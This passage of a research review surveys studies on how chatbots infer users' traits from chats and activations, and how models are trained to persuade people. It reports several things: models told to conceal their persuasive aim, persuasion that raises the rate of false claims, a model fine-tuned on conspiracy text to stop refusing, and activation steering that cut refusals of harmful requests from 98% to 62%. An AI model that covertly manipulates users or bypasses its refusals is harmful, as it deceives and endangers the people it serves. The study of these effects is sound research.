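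The same model with the same weights produced all three results, so the difference came from the questions it asked. People found the probing about as natural and pleasant as friendly questions. A company that wanted to know its users' personalities would probably gain more from changing the chatbot's instructions than from another round of training. However, real chat histories are much longer than 15 messages.

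In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 people. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model that predates chatbots like ChatGPT, to sort users into three levels of each personality trait. The model beat random guessing in several cases, most clearly for extraversion in conversations about relationships and personal reflection, where its accuracy was 44% higher than the baseline in relative terms. If the baseline were one in three, that would mean 48% correct. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports a top accuracy of 61% but gives no baseline. Results were better for longer histories and poor for conscientiousness.

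Longer text doesn't guarantee that models will infer personality accurately. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) gave GPT-4.1 Mini and two other models 555 interviews in which people talked about recent emotional and social experiences. They concluded that the models' ability to infer personality was still limited and advised caution about clinical uses. Overall, models can infer a modest amount about temperament from ordinary chats, and much more about where someone lives or what they do.

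### Looking for a user model inside the network

All of these tests ask a model directly about the user. But a chatbot might adapt its answers to a guess about the user that it never states, so researchers also look inside the network. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a fact off these numbers:

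$$p=\sigma(\theta\cdot x)$$

Here *x* is the list of activations at one point in the text, θ is the list of weights the probe learns from labelled examples, and σ turns the weighted sum into a probability. A probe for university education learns which activations tend to be high when the user has a degree. Training the probe doesn't change the model's own weights.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, inferred user attributes from the activations of Llama-2-Chat 13B, which has 5,120 activations per layer at each token. They couldn't find enough real conversations with labelled users, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write thousands of conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They added "I think the age of this user is" (or the equivalent for another attribute) to the end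 of each conversation and trained a probe on the activations at the last word.

They then tested whether such information affects answers. They trained a second set of probes on the model's activations at the end of the user's last message, then added a multiple of each probe's weights to the activations. This makes the model treat the user as richer or poorer, for example, without changing the conversation's text. In one case, the chatbot had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When the researchers shifted its activations towards low socioeconomic status, it told the user that there were no direct flights.

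For each attribute, they asked 30 questions, produced two answers to each with opposite shifts, and had GPT-4 match each answer to a kind of user. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table's last column gives GPT-4's success rate. The word counts come from a later check, described below.

| Attribute | Always guessing the largest group | Word counts | Probe | Shifted answers identified |
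|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% | 93% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% | 97% |

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) shows that an ordinary classifier, trained on counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters in the same conversations, does almost exactly as well as the probes without using a language model. Always guessing the largest group is therefore the wrong baseline, even though the probes look excellent against it. The conversations came from models instructed to make the user's attribute show, so any method could find it in the wording.

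Garg proposes scoring a probe by how much of the available room it uses:

$$U=\frac{R-F}{C-F}$$

*R* is the probe's accuracy, *F* is the floor (the accuracy possible from the surface of the text alone) and *C* is the ceiling (the best accuracy possible with the full text, set here to 1). For gender, *U* is (0.94 − 0.92)/(1 − 0.92), or about a quarter, but the gap between floor and ceiling is so small that this figure is mostly noise. Other probes clearly beat the floor. One that learned to separate true from false statements about the sizes of numbers also scored 0.97 on Spanish–English translations, where the word-based classifier scored 0.49, giving a *U* of 0.94.

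Chen and colleagues noticed that accuracy rose in deeper layers and took this as a sign that the probe wasn't simply reading the raw text. Garg's result weakens that argument, because later layers may just arrange the same clues in a form that a simple probe can use. Llama-2 may still have a user model. As Garg says, the published accuracies can't show whether it does, and testing this would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

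The dashboard study also tested the probes on 19 real people, who watched the model's guesses about them change as they chatted. After six turns, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average, and several participants were surprised by their accuracy. But all 19 had degrees, all or nearly all were between 18 and 64, and 11 were women, so guessing "adult, college-educated, female" for everyone would have been right about 86% of the time.

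The experiments with shifted activations are better evidence, since word counts can't explain why an answer changes when the text stays the same. They show that shifting the model's activations in a particular direction can change how it treats a user. But the model may not rely on that direction in normal use, and the direction may also represent things other than the attribute it is named after. For example, a direction labelled "low socioeconomic status" could also represent brevity or a preference for cheap options.

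### From role-played users to real conversations

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tried to avoid relying on artificial conversations. They first tested probes trained on explicit cues, made by putting a statement about the user before an unrelated request. On Llama-3.1-8B, these probes scored 0.99 on similar examples but 0.43 on natural conversations, where probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70. The probes trained on explicit cues therefore mostly detect something other than what the model uses to judge users who never describe themselves.

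In their own method, the researchers first show the model conversations, about half of them from WildChat, and ask it multiple-choice questions about each user. The model assigns a probability to each option. The researchers then compress the model's activations from each conversation into 128 numbers and add these to a second copy of the model, which sees the question but not the conversation. They train the compression until the second copy gives the same probabilities as the first. Any information the second copy has about the user must therefore come from the 128 numbers.

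When Holmov and colleagues shifted the numbers from one answer towards another, such as from male to female, Llama-3.1-8B switched its answer 78% of the time. Shifting the original activations switched it 21% of the time, and random changes 13%. The steering wasn't very precise, because answers about other attributes also switched 37% of the time.

Llama normally refused 98% of harmful requests in a standard test. When Holmov and colleagues shifted its guess about the user's intent from hostile to harmless, it refused only 62% of the same requests. Shifting its guess about gender had no more effect than a random change. So a model's guesses about its user can affect important decisions, and the user may never see those guesses. Holmov and colleagues also cite Zhong and colleagues (2026), who found that frontier models change their behaviour according to who they take the user to be and rarely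 mention it.

These results don't show that the picture is accurate, because the method measures what a model assumes about a user, and WildChat has no record of who most users are. When Holmov and colleagues averaged these pictures, the default user in all three models they studied was male, European, middle-income and apolitical. This fits the errors in the donated histories, where Llama misclassified many women as men and placed Nigerians and Pakistanis in the West. A model may well act just as confidently on its guess about a user when the guess is a stereotype.

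The study also doesn't show that the models learned to form these pictures by training on conversations. It used WildChat to train the compression and kept the models frozen.

### Predicting a group and predicting a person

A model can describe a population perfectly and still be useless for predicting what individual members will do. Suppose 100 people tell a chatbot about a quarrel like the one between the sisters, and that if it suggests a phone call, 60 of them will reject the idea and 40 will accept it. A model that predicts rejection for 60 people picked at random and acceptance for the other 40 gets the group's average exactly right, even though its prediction for each person is random.

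Of the 60 people who reject the call, the model on average predicts rejection for 60%, or 36 people. Of the 40 who accept, it predicts acceptance for 40%, or 16 people. It is therefore right about 52 of the 100 individuals on average, and shuffling its predictions among them would make no difference on average. A cruder model that predicts rejection for everybody gets the group's split badly wrong but is right about 60 people.

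Training on real chats can teach a user simulator, such as the one in *Flipping the Dialogue*, how users write, how they rephrase a request and when they give up. This is knowledge about users in general, so the simulator could write believable messages from a woman with a difficult sister without being able to predict what a particular woman in that situation will say.

Pushing a language model to act more like a user seems to weaken some of the traits that distinguish one user from another. Models that play users tend to sound like assistants, and *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) studies this by shifting a simulator's activations towards the user role. Each simulated user also had a profile with a particular style of writing and interacting. GPT-5 Mini ranked four versions of the simulator, from no shift to a strong one, by how clearly they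 expressed the profile. On most traits, stronger shifts made the profile less clear. For how deeply a user explores a subject, the average rank worsened from 2.19 to 2.84, where 1 is best and 4 is worst.

Digital twins are designed to model individuals. In the best-known study, from 2024, Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave the interviews to a language model, which then answered surveys in each person's place. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reports that the resulting agents replicated participants' responses with 85% accuracy. That figure is relative to how well people reproduced their own answers two weeks later, so it isn't the share of answers the agents got right. If someone gives the same answer 80% of the time and the agent matches 68% of that person's answers, the agent scores 85%. The adjustment is sensible because no model can be expected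 to predict people better than they predict themselves.

The agents had a lot of information about each person from a two-hour interview. They were not trained on the interviews, so the result shows what a capable model can do with that information in context. The result also concerns survey answers, and people's behaviour can differ even from what they have just said they will do.

*Words or Deeds?* (2026) tested how well eight language models could predict the choices of 42 people who played a series of games while talking to an AI agent. Players stated a decision in the conversation in 646 rounds and stuck to it in 470 of them (73%). A model could match that accuracy by taking players at their word, so it has to do better than 73% in these rounds before its predictions show any insight into the player. Of the 41 players who ever stated a decision, 31 went back on at least one.

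The woman in the running example might likewise say she will phone her sister and then not do it. A model trained on her conversations, or on millions of others, would often have only the promise to learn from. Chat logs contain much more about what people say they will do than about what they did, unless users come back and report what happened.

### Training, general capability or more context?

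Most of the results so far depend little on training on user conversations, because models can learn from general internet text that, for example, hook turns suggest Melbourne. On the Reddit profiles, accuracy rose from 51% to 66% between the smallest and largest Llama-2 models, which differ mainly in size. Staab and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on an established contest in guessing authors' attributes from tweets, and it beat all earlier systems by a wide margin without any training for the task. On the donated chat histories, Llama-3.3-70B also had no special training, and it predicted country and gender much better than the conventional classifier.

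Other gains come from giving models more context about the user. Personality guesses improved with longer histories, and the dashboard's guesses became more accurate as people kept chatting. With the donated histories, Llama typically needed 70% of a user's messages before its guess settled on the right age bracket.

Training on conversations can teach some of these skills. The RoBERTa classifiers, for example, learned to recognise extraverts from ChatGPT logs. But those logs were paired with personality questionnaires, which ordinary chat logs don't include. Comparing the classifiers with random guessing also doesn't show how much a modern model would gain from the same training.

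In their flight task, Hwang and colleagues made a proper comparison of prediction before and after training. The large gain makes it plausible that similar training on real users would help, but the travellers were simulated. Evidence from real people is mostly about what they like. Akbulut and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Kirk and colleagues in which users preferred answers from models fine-tuned on users' preferences over those from models given personal information in the prompt.

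None of these studies measures how training on deployment conversations affects a model's accuracy about real people's attributes or later choices. Researchers could probably test this directly with open models by training one on WildChat and comparing its accuracy before and after on donated histories like those of Zaman and Garimella, with predictions from word counts as a baseline. However, WildChat is public, so a recent model may already have seen some of it during pre-training, in which case the experiment would underestimate what models learn from such conversations.

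## Training models on conversations that changed people's minds

The evidence is more direct for steering than for prediction, because researchers have trained models on earlier conversations and measured the effect on people. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with British adults about 707 political issues. They then trained models on some of those conversations to make them more persuasive, and tested these models on people again.

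### Measuring a change of mind

Each participant read a policy proposal, such as that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants rated three statements about the policy from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. They then talked for two to ten turns with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statements again. The conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average, although participants needed only two turns to be paid.

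A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic, such as cats or working from home. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points (pp) on the 0 to 100 scale. GPT-4o moved people by 8 to 9pp without any special training. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1pp. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

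The models also had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. Participants knew they might talk to an AI but learned the purpose only afterwards, so the effects are not purely those of open persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues report 76,977 participants across three experiments, but this total includes many repeat participants, and only 42,357 different people took part. Some people in the later experiments had therefore probably contributed to the training data. This overlap matters less because the researchers assigned each person an issue at random from a long list in each experiment.

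### Copying successes and scoring replies

The first experiment supplied the training data for two methods, one of which was imitation. The researchers discarded conversations with the weakest models, then predicted each remaining participant's final rating from their initial rating, the issue, and facts such as age and party. They kept the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction, and fine-tuned two open Llama models on 9,270 of them.

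The other method used a reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations, cut off at different points, to predict how persuasive each would turn out to be. At every turn of a new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies. The reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. This is called best-of-*k* selection, where *k* is the number of candidates. It doesn't change the persuading model's weights, so all the learning is in the reward model.

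The table shows the effect of each version in percentage points. OpenAI and xAI don't release the weights of the commercial models, so the researchers could test those only with the reward model.

| Model | No persuasion training | Imitation | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.93 | 6.72 | 8.97 | 9.07 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 7.64 | 7.81 | 9.76 | 9.93 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.38 | – | 8.09 | – |
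| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.62 | – | 8.89 | – |
| Grok-3 | 9.05 | – | 9.66 | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.51 | – | 11.78 | – |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.76 | – | 12.74 | – |

Across the two Llama models, the reward model added 2.32pp (95% confidence interval 1.89 to 2.75). Imitation added 0.26pp, which is too little to distinguish from zero. The commercial models gained much less from the reward model. There was no gain (−0.08pp) in the second experiment, which used 12 candidates, and a gain of 0.80pp in the third, which used 20. The weighted average is 0.63pp.

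### The best of twelve

Some simple statistics help to explain these differences. Suppose the candidate replies vary in how far they would move the participant, with a standard deviation of σ. If the replies follow a normal distribution, the best of 12 will on average be 1.63 standard deviations better than a typical one. But the reward model can't see which reply is really best. It has only a prediction, which correlates with the truth to some degree ρ, between 0 (useless) and 1 (perfect). The expected gain from choosing one reply is then

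$$G=\rho\,\sigma\,m_k$$

where *m*ₖ is the expected maximum of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution, so that *m*₁₂ ≈ 1.63.

Suppose, for illustration, that σ is 1pp and ρ is only 0.2. Each choice then gains 0.2 × 1 × 1.63, or about 0.33pp. If the gains from seven turns add up, the total is about 2.3pp, close to what the Llama models gained. Other values of σ and ρ would fit equally well, but the example shows that a reward model can score individual replies inaccurately and still make a conversation noticeably more persuasive.

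If another model writes 12 replies so alike that σ is 0.5pp, the total gain halves to 1.1pp. Raising the number of candidates to 20 increases the total only to 1.3pp, because *m*₂₀ is only 1.87. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models gained less because their developers' training may make their replies more consistent, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. The candidates were also more alike than they had to be, because all the candidates in a conversation followed the same persuasion strategy, assigned at random from eight. The researchers therefore expect that a reward model that also chose among strategies would do better.

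Similar arithmetic may explain why imitation did so little. The top quarter of a normal distribution averages 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen conversations look like great successes. But how far people move also depends on their mood, openness and care in using the rating scale. If conversation quality correlated at 0.1 with the unexplained movement, the chosen conversations would be only 0.13 standard deviations better than average. A model that copies them mostly learns to argue about as well as the models that produced them. The reward model was trained on the same noisy ratings, but it learned from failures as well as successes, and noise tends to cancel out over tens of thousands of conversations. Jin and colleagues also got more from contrast than from imitation.

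### How much came from the conversations?

With the reward model, Llama-3.1-8B became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems from small open models. However, the reward model in their experiment was a fine-tuned GPT-4o that evaluated 12 drafts at every turn, so a laptop could run the small model but not the whole system.

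This also makes it harder to say what the training data contributed. Even without fine-tuning, GPT-4o might be quite good at picking the most convincing of 12 replies, because it is more capable than the model that wrote them. None of the experiments used GPT-4o without fine-tuning as the judge, so some of the 2.32pp may come from its general ability rather than from training on what had changed people's minds.

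The GPT-4.5 results suggest that the record of conversations contributed something. GPT-4.5 is probably much larger than GPT-4o, yet it gained 1.27pp in the third experiment when a reward model made from GPT-4o chose its replies. General ability alone doesn't easily explain that gain. But GPT-4.5 had gained only 0.06pp in the second experiment, which used fewer candidate replies and fewer participants.

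### What personal facts added

The study also tested whether models persuade better when they have information about the participant. In the first experiment, half of the models' prompts included the participant's initial rating and written reasons. For the later experiments, the researchers trained both the imitation models and the reward model on data in which about half the conversations came with personal information. This included the rating and reasons, plus nine other details: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and the importance of the issue. They then compared each system with and without this information about the new participant.

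| Experiment and training | Open models | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| First: no persuasion training | +0.06 | −0.06 and +0.62 |
| Second: no persuasion training | +0.25 | −0.20 |
| Second: imitation | +0.02 | – |
| Second: reward model | +0.89 | +0.78 |
| Second: imitation and reward model | +0.94 | – |
| Third: no persuasion training | – | +0.77 |
| Third: reward model | – | +0.35 |

The pooled gain is real but small, at 0.43pp (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) on top of an effect of 8.5pp without personal information. No estimate in the table reaches 1pp, though some confidence intervals extend to about 2pp.

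In the second experiment, the open models seemed to benefit from personal information only when the reward model had it too. This would fit Jin and colleagues' finding that a user profile helped much more after training. But in the third experiment, commercial models gained more from personal information without the reward model than with it, so the pattern may well be due to chance.

Personal information can help only if different people respond to different arguments. If a fact about heating bills moves everyone by about the same amount, knowing a participant's age or party doesn't help the model. Hackenburg and colleagues take their results as evidence that such differences between people are small. But participants explained their views as they argued, so even a model given no personal information could respond to what they said. The comparison therefore measures how much the supplied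 information adds to what a model can learn from the conversation, which is less than the total value of knowing about the participant.

Together, the two tables suggest that the reward model mostly learned a general way of persuading people. It added more than 2pp to the open models overall, while information about the individual added less than 1pp.

### More facts, and more false ones

Part of this general method seems to be using a lot of facts. The most effective of the eight strategies was telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6pp, compared with 8.3pp for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Strategies that depend more on understanding the person did worse than the plain instruction. Appealing to the participant's moral values moved people by 0.8pp less, and drawing out the participant's views before arguing by 1.5pp less.

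Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in each conversation, and its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Across the strategies, each extra claim was associated with a further 0.30 percentage points of persuasion. The researchers estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasion between all the conditions they tested.

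The number of claims seems to explain less of what the reward model learned. On the Llama models, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30pp per claim, this comes to about 0.35pp, or 15% of the 2.32pp gain. This estimate is rough because the per-claim figure comes from comparing strategies, and the reward model may have selected better claims as well as more of them. Still, most of what it learned remains unidentified, and could be the order of arguments, the tone, or how replies deal with objections.

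On the Llama models, the share of claims that a fact-checking model rated as accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points with the reward model and rose by 4.9 points with imitation. The drop was larger for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, whose claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to use facts and 78% of the time under the other strategies.

The false claims don't seem to have made the conversations more persuasive. In one test, the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to make up information. It made more false claims than when told to use facts honestly, but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model that makes as many claims as it can runs out of true ones. The researchers also used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 percentage points and contained 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate.

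OpenAI's own training had a larger effect on persuasiveness than anything the researchers did to a commercial model. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two are thought to be the same size. The share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI may have used conversations with users in this training, but it hasn't published a breakdown.

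### Would the pattern hold elsewhere?

The personal information in the study was limited to demographic and political facts, whereas someone who has talked to a chatbot for a year may have revealed debts, fears and old grievances. The study also used topics such as net zero, on which much the same argument can persuade everybody. The woman quarrelling with her sister has her own reasons for not phoning, and statistics about family disputes probably won't change her mind. The study can't rule out that information about the individual could matter far more for a decision like hers than it did for the topics tested.

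Each conversation was also short and unconnected to any other. A reward model trained on such data can learn which reply works on a stranger within ten minutes, but not how to build trust over months or wait for a better moment, because the data contain no examples of either. A company whose users come back every day could collect them.

Payment may instead have made the effects larger than they would be outside the study. The participants had agreed to spend time on a survey, and they read long, unsolicited political messages that Hackenburg and colleagues doubt people would put up with in ordinary life. The researchers are less worried about their unrepresentative sample, since weighting it to match the British population by age, sex and education left their main findings intact.

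Finally, the newest models in the study date from early 2025. A more capable model might make better use of personal information, which would weaken the conclusion that persuasion is mostly a general skill. It might instead write such consistently good replies that selecting among them adds nothing, which would strengthen that conclusion.

### Training in stages

A smaller study found almost the opposite about imitation. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B in three stages and had 835 Americans read texts on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation. They started with a version that someone had already altered to refuse fewer requests. It still sometimes refused to write persuasively, so they first trained it on web pages about conspiracy theories, which stopped the refusals. They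 then trained it to imitate arguments from a collection published by Anthropic.

Only the last stage, preference optimisation, used measured changes of opinion. Anthropic's collection records how far each argument moved its readers. The researchers paired arguments for the same claim where one had clearly moved people further than the other, and trained the model to favour the more effective one. Their method resembles direct preference optimisation, but trains the model towards a fixed gap in preference between the two arguments instead of widening the gap indefinitely.

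Imitation increased the average change in opinion from 0.103 to 0.178 on the study's rating scale, an effect of 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimisation then raised it only to 0.185, a further 0.03 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Every model-written text used the reader's profile, so we can't tell from this study how much personal information contributed.

The conflict with the larger study is probably smaller than it looks. Hackenburg and colleagues began with models that could already hold a conversation and argue, so those models had little left to learn from imitation. Dalmiere and colleagues began with a model that had just been trained on text from conspiracy websites, and it had more to learn about writing an ordinary argument. Their imitation stage also used the arguments regardless of how persuasive they had been, so its success is little evidence about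 whether models can learn from which arguments changed people's minds.

The failure of the last stage is more relevant, but it is weak evidence. The paired arguments came from the same collection as the imitation data, so they contained little that was new to the model. The researchers chose the training settings by having another AI model check whether the output was coherent, and never checked whether those settings made the output more persuasive. They didn't register their analysis in advance, and training affected people differently depending on their initial opinions, which complicates the comparison of averages. Another reason for caution is that texts by GPT-4 moved readers no more than neutral texts did, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found clear effects from single messages by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

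### Persuading simulated people

Measuring real changes of opinion is slow and expensive, so much of the later work trains models to persuade other models. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a model with 3 billion parameters learned by reinforcement learning to persuade the larger Llama-3.1-8B. It also became better at persuading two models from other companies, which suggests that it had learned more than how to exploit a quirk of Llama. It remained less persuasive than the leading models of the time. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) similarly uses simulated users to reduce the need for human-annotated dialogues, but warns that these users can be biased or drift out of character.

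A reward at the end of a conversation doesn't show which message persuaded the listener. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore reward the persuading model at every turn. After each message, they ask the simulated listener three questions and infer its current belief from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. Doing this with a real person would mean interrupting the conversation after every message to ask for a rating.

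All of this depends on whether simulated listeners change their minds as people do. Version 12 of Meta's AI characters did well with the reward model but not with real users, which shows the risk of relying on a substitute for people. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) tries to make simulation more reliable by combining experiments on 171 people with a simulator that breaks each persuasive message into separate points, updates a set of linked beliefs, and writes the listener's next reply. If simulators like this one became accurate, a developer could produce as many examples of changed minds as it liked without persuading anyone, but experiments with real people would first have to establish that accuracy.

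### What an ordinary chat log lacks

Hackenburg and colleagues trained models on conversations that each came with a rating from before and another from after, which ordinary chat logs from deployment don't have. From the log of the woman's conversation, a company can see her objection and her thumbs-up, but not whether she now thinks her sister has a point.

The company could try to infer from a user's messages whether she changed her mind. But AI classifiers struggle to recognise even praise and complaints, and people who change their minds often don't say so. The company could also ask users for their opinions before and after a conversation, which would make the product much like the British experiment. Or it could use actions it can already record, such as a purchase or a return visit. Similarly, Meta already measures engagement and Cursor measures accepted code. A model trained on such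 records could become better at steering what people do without anyone measuring what they believe.

Ordinary logs do contain the two other signals used to train the reward model: the user's next message and whether the user gave the latest reply a thumbs-up. Hackenburg and colleagues trained the model to predict these as well as persuasion, to keep it from overfitting the persuasion data. They didn't test a reward model trained on these two signals alone, which would be much closer to what a company could do with the logs it already has. However, a thumbs-up in the experiment meant that a message was especially compelling, whereas chatbot users may give one because they feel understood.

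## Whether knowing the person makes a model more persuasive

In the British experiments on political persuasion, personal information about the participant added only 0.43 percentage points to a model's effect. Other research seems to contradict this. In the best-known example, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 with personal information had 81% higher odds of increasing people's agreement. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers compare a personalised message with and what they count as persuasion.

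### Compared with whom?

Salvi and colleagues had people debate either another person or GPT-4, which in some debates received sociodemographic facts about its opponent. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) reports that the result, given as 81.2% in some accounts and 81.7% in others, is relative to a human opponent. The figure therefore doesn't isolate the effect of those facts, because it also includes any advantage GPT-4 would have had over a person without them.

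A rise in odds also sounds bigger than the matching rise in probability. If two persuaders are equally good, the odds that a given one does better are 1 to 1. Raising those odds by 81.7% makes them 1.817 to 1, which is a probability of 1.817/2.817, or 64.5%. This fits how *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the result, which is that GPT-4 with personal information beat its human opponents in roughly two-thirds of debates.

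The value of the information is the difference between how persuasive GPT-4 is with it and without it. Salvi and colleagues tested both versions. The 81.7% doesn't measure that difference, but Eder and colleagues write that the information made GPT-4 significantly more effective. The experiment was fairly small for measuring this gain, with 300 participants for each version according to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025). An experiment of that size would almost certainly miss a gain as small as the British one, so the two results may not conflict.

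The meta-analysis pools 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants and finds no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. It can't settle whether personalisation makes a model more persuasive, because only one of the 12 estimates, from Salvi and colleagues, involves personalisation.

In a 2024 preprint, White and colleagues found that people gave more to charity after a personalised conversation with a chatbot about the charity than after an impersonal one about something else. Because the topics also differed, an impersonal conversation about the charity might have had the same effect.

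### Fitting the message to the wrong person

A fair test compares a personalised message with a good generic message on the same subject. Many studies instead compare a message that matches the reader with one that matches somebody else. If *P* is the effect of the matched message, *G* that of the generic one and *M* that of the mismatched one, then

$$P-M=(P-G)+(G-M)$$

Here *P* − *G* is the persuasion gained by knowing the reader, and *G* − *M* is the persuasion lost by being wrong about the reader. A study without a generic message can measure only their sum.

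Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) measured all three effects in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, in two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans. Each participant read six short social media posts asking for donations to different cancer charities, and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the other half. Personalised posts targeted readers by age group, gender, political leaning (left or right) and whether they were religious. Falsely personalised posts targeted the reader's opposite, so an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal meant for a young, left-leaning woman with no religion.

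In the first experiment, personalised posts raised no more than generic ones, and falsely personalised posts raised less. In the second, readers gave the average personalised post 13.7% of their bonus, compared with 11.1% for a generic post and 11.0% for a falsely personalised one. The gain from true personalisation was about a quarter of a cent per post. Because the bonus was fixed, part of that gain may have been money that readers would otherwise have given to the other charities.

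GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments, so the model can't have made better use of the profiles in the second. The human writers were students trained in behavioural science in the first experiment, and members of the public writing for people like themselves in the second. The new writers, the new readers or chance could explain why personalisation helped only in the second experiment.

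Participants in the second experiment also rated how persuasive each post was, on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4.5's posts averaged 4.93 when personalised, 4.94 when generic and 4.55 when falsely personalised. Without the generic posts, the study would have seemed to show that accurate personalisation raised ratings by 0.38 points, when in fact false personalisation lowered them. Knowing the reader may therefore help mainly by preventing mistakes. A chatbot that wrongly assumed the woman in the running example had no job might suggest that she move in with her mother, and she might then ignore the rest of what it said.

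In the first of two advertising experiments by Meguellati and colleagues, GPT-3.5 wrote one-line advertisements for a fictional phone, some aimed at people high in openness and others at people high in neuroticism. There was no generic message. Each of 400 participants rated one advertisement, written either by the model or by a person. Among those who saw the model's openness advertisement, people high in openness rated their interest in buying the phone at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.69 for everyone else. Among those who saw the neuroticism advertisement, people high in neuroticism were less interested than everyone else (3.77 against 4.15), though this difference could be due to chance.

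Both groups in each comparison read the same advertisement, so the results may depend more on the readers' personalities than on how well the advertisement matched them. People who enjoy new things may be keener on any new phone, and anxious people may be slower to buy one. Human-written advertisements produced the same pattern, as this explanation predicts, with openness scores of 4.33 and 3.68.

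In the second experiment, 800 people chose between an AI-made advertisement and a human-made one, neither tailored to them. They preferred the AI-made one 59.1% of the time, and 63.0% of the time when both appealed to expert authority. The AI-made advertisements came from newer models and included pictures, so the results aren't comparable with those of the first experiment. But they show that a model can outperform human advertisers without a profile of the person it is trying to persuade.

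### Better evidence on both sides

Matz and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence, because they compared personalised messages with non-personalised ones. In four studies, ChatGPT wrote consumer, political and health messages to fit people's psychological profiles, such as personality traits or political ideology. According to Akbulut and colleagues, people found the personalised messages significantly more persuasive, and the messages had significantly more influence on outcomes such as willingness to pay or donate. Eder and colleagues add that the gains were clearest for openness and extraversion. They also describe work by Simchon and colleagues, in which AI-written political advertisements were more persuasive when they fitted readers' personalities, though the effect on any individual was small.

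On the other side, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested political microtargeting, which means adapting campaign messages to small groups or individuals. Later papers count their study among those that found little or no benefit over a strong generic message. Argyle and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion after comparing four kinds of persuasive AI, including one that microtargeted its messages and one that interacted with the participant. All four changed attitudes relative to a control group, but neither microtargeting nor interaction clearly did much better than a single generic message.

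The positive results come mostly from studies of ratings, purchases and donations, and the null results from studies of political attitudes. This may be because personal information matters more for private decisions, since an appeal to buy a phone can emphasize adventure for one reader and reliability for another. But the private decisions in these experiments were trivial, and the profiles contained little information.

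### Finding an argument persuasive and being persuaded

Ratings of persuasiveness are weaker evidence than the other two outcomes, changed attitudes and changed behaviour. Hölbling and colleagues warn that these ratings may overstate real persuasion, because people may say what seems expected of them or imagine a reaction they wouldn't actually have.

Another problem is that a high persuasiveness rating can simply mean the participant liked the model's conclusion, as an experiment by Eder and colleagues suggests. They had 1,000 people discuss a controversial topic, such as whether space exploration is a worthwhile investment, with a GPT-5 model for three to five minutes. The model took a randomly chosen side and acted as either an extrovert or an introvert. Participants found it more persuasive, warmer, more competent and more trustworthy when it shared their opinion, even though it then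 had the least to persuade them of.

Matching the model's personality to the participant's had little effect. Introverts even rated the introverted model less trustworthy and less competent, which counts against the idea that people are most open to someone like themselves.

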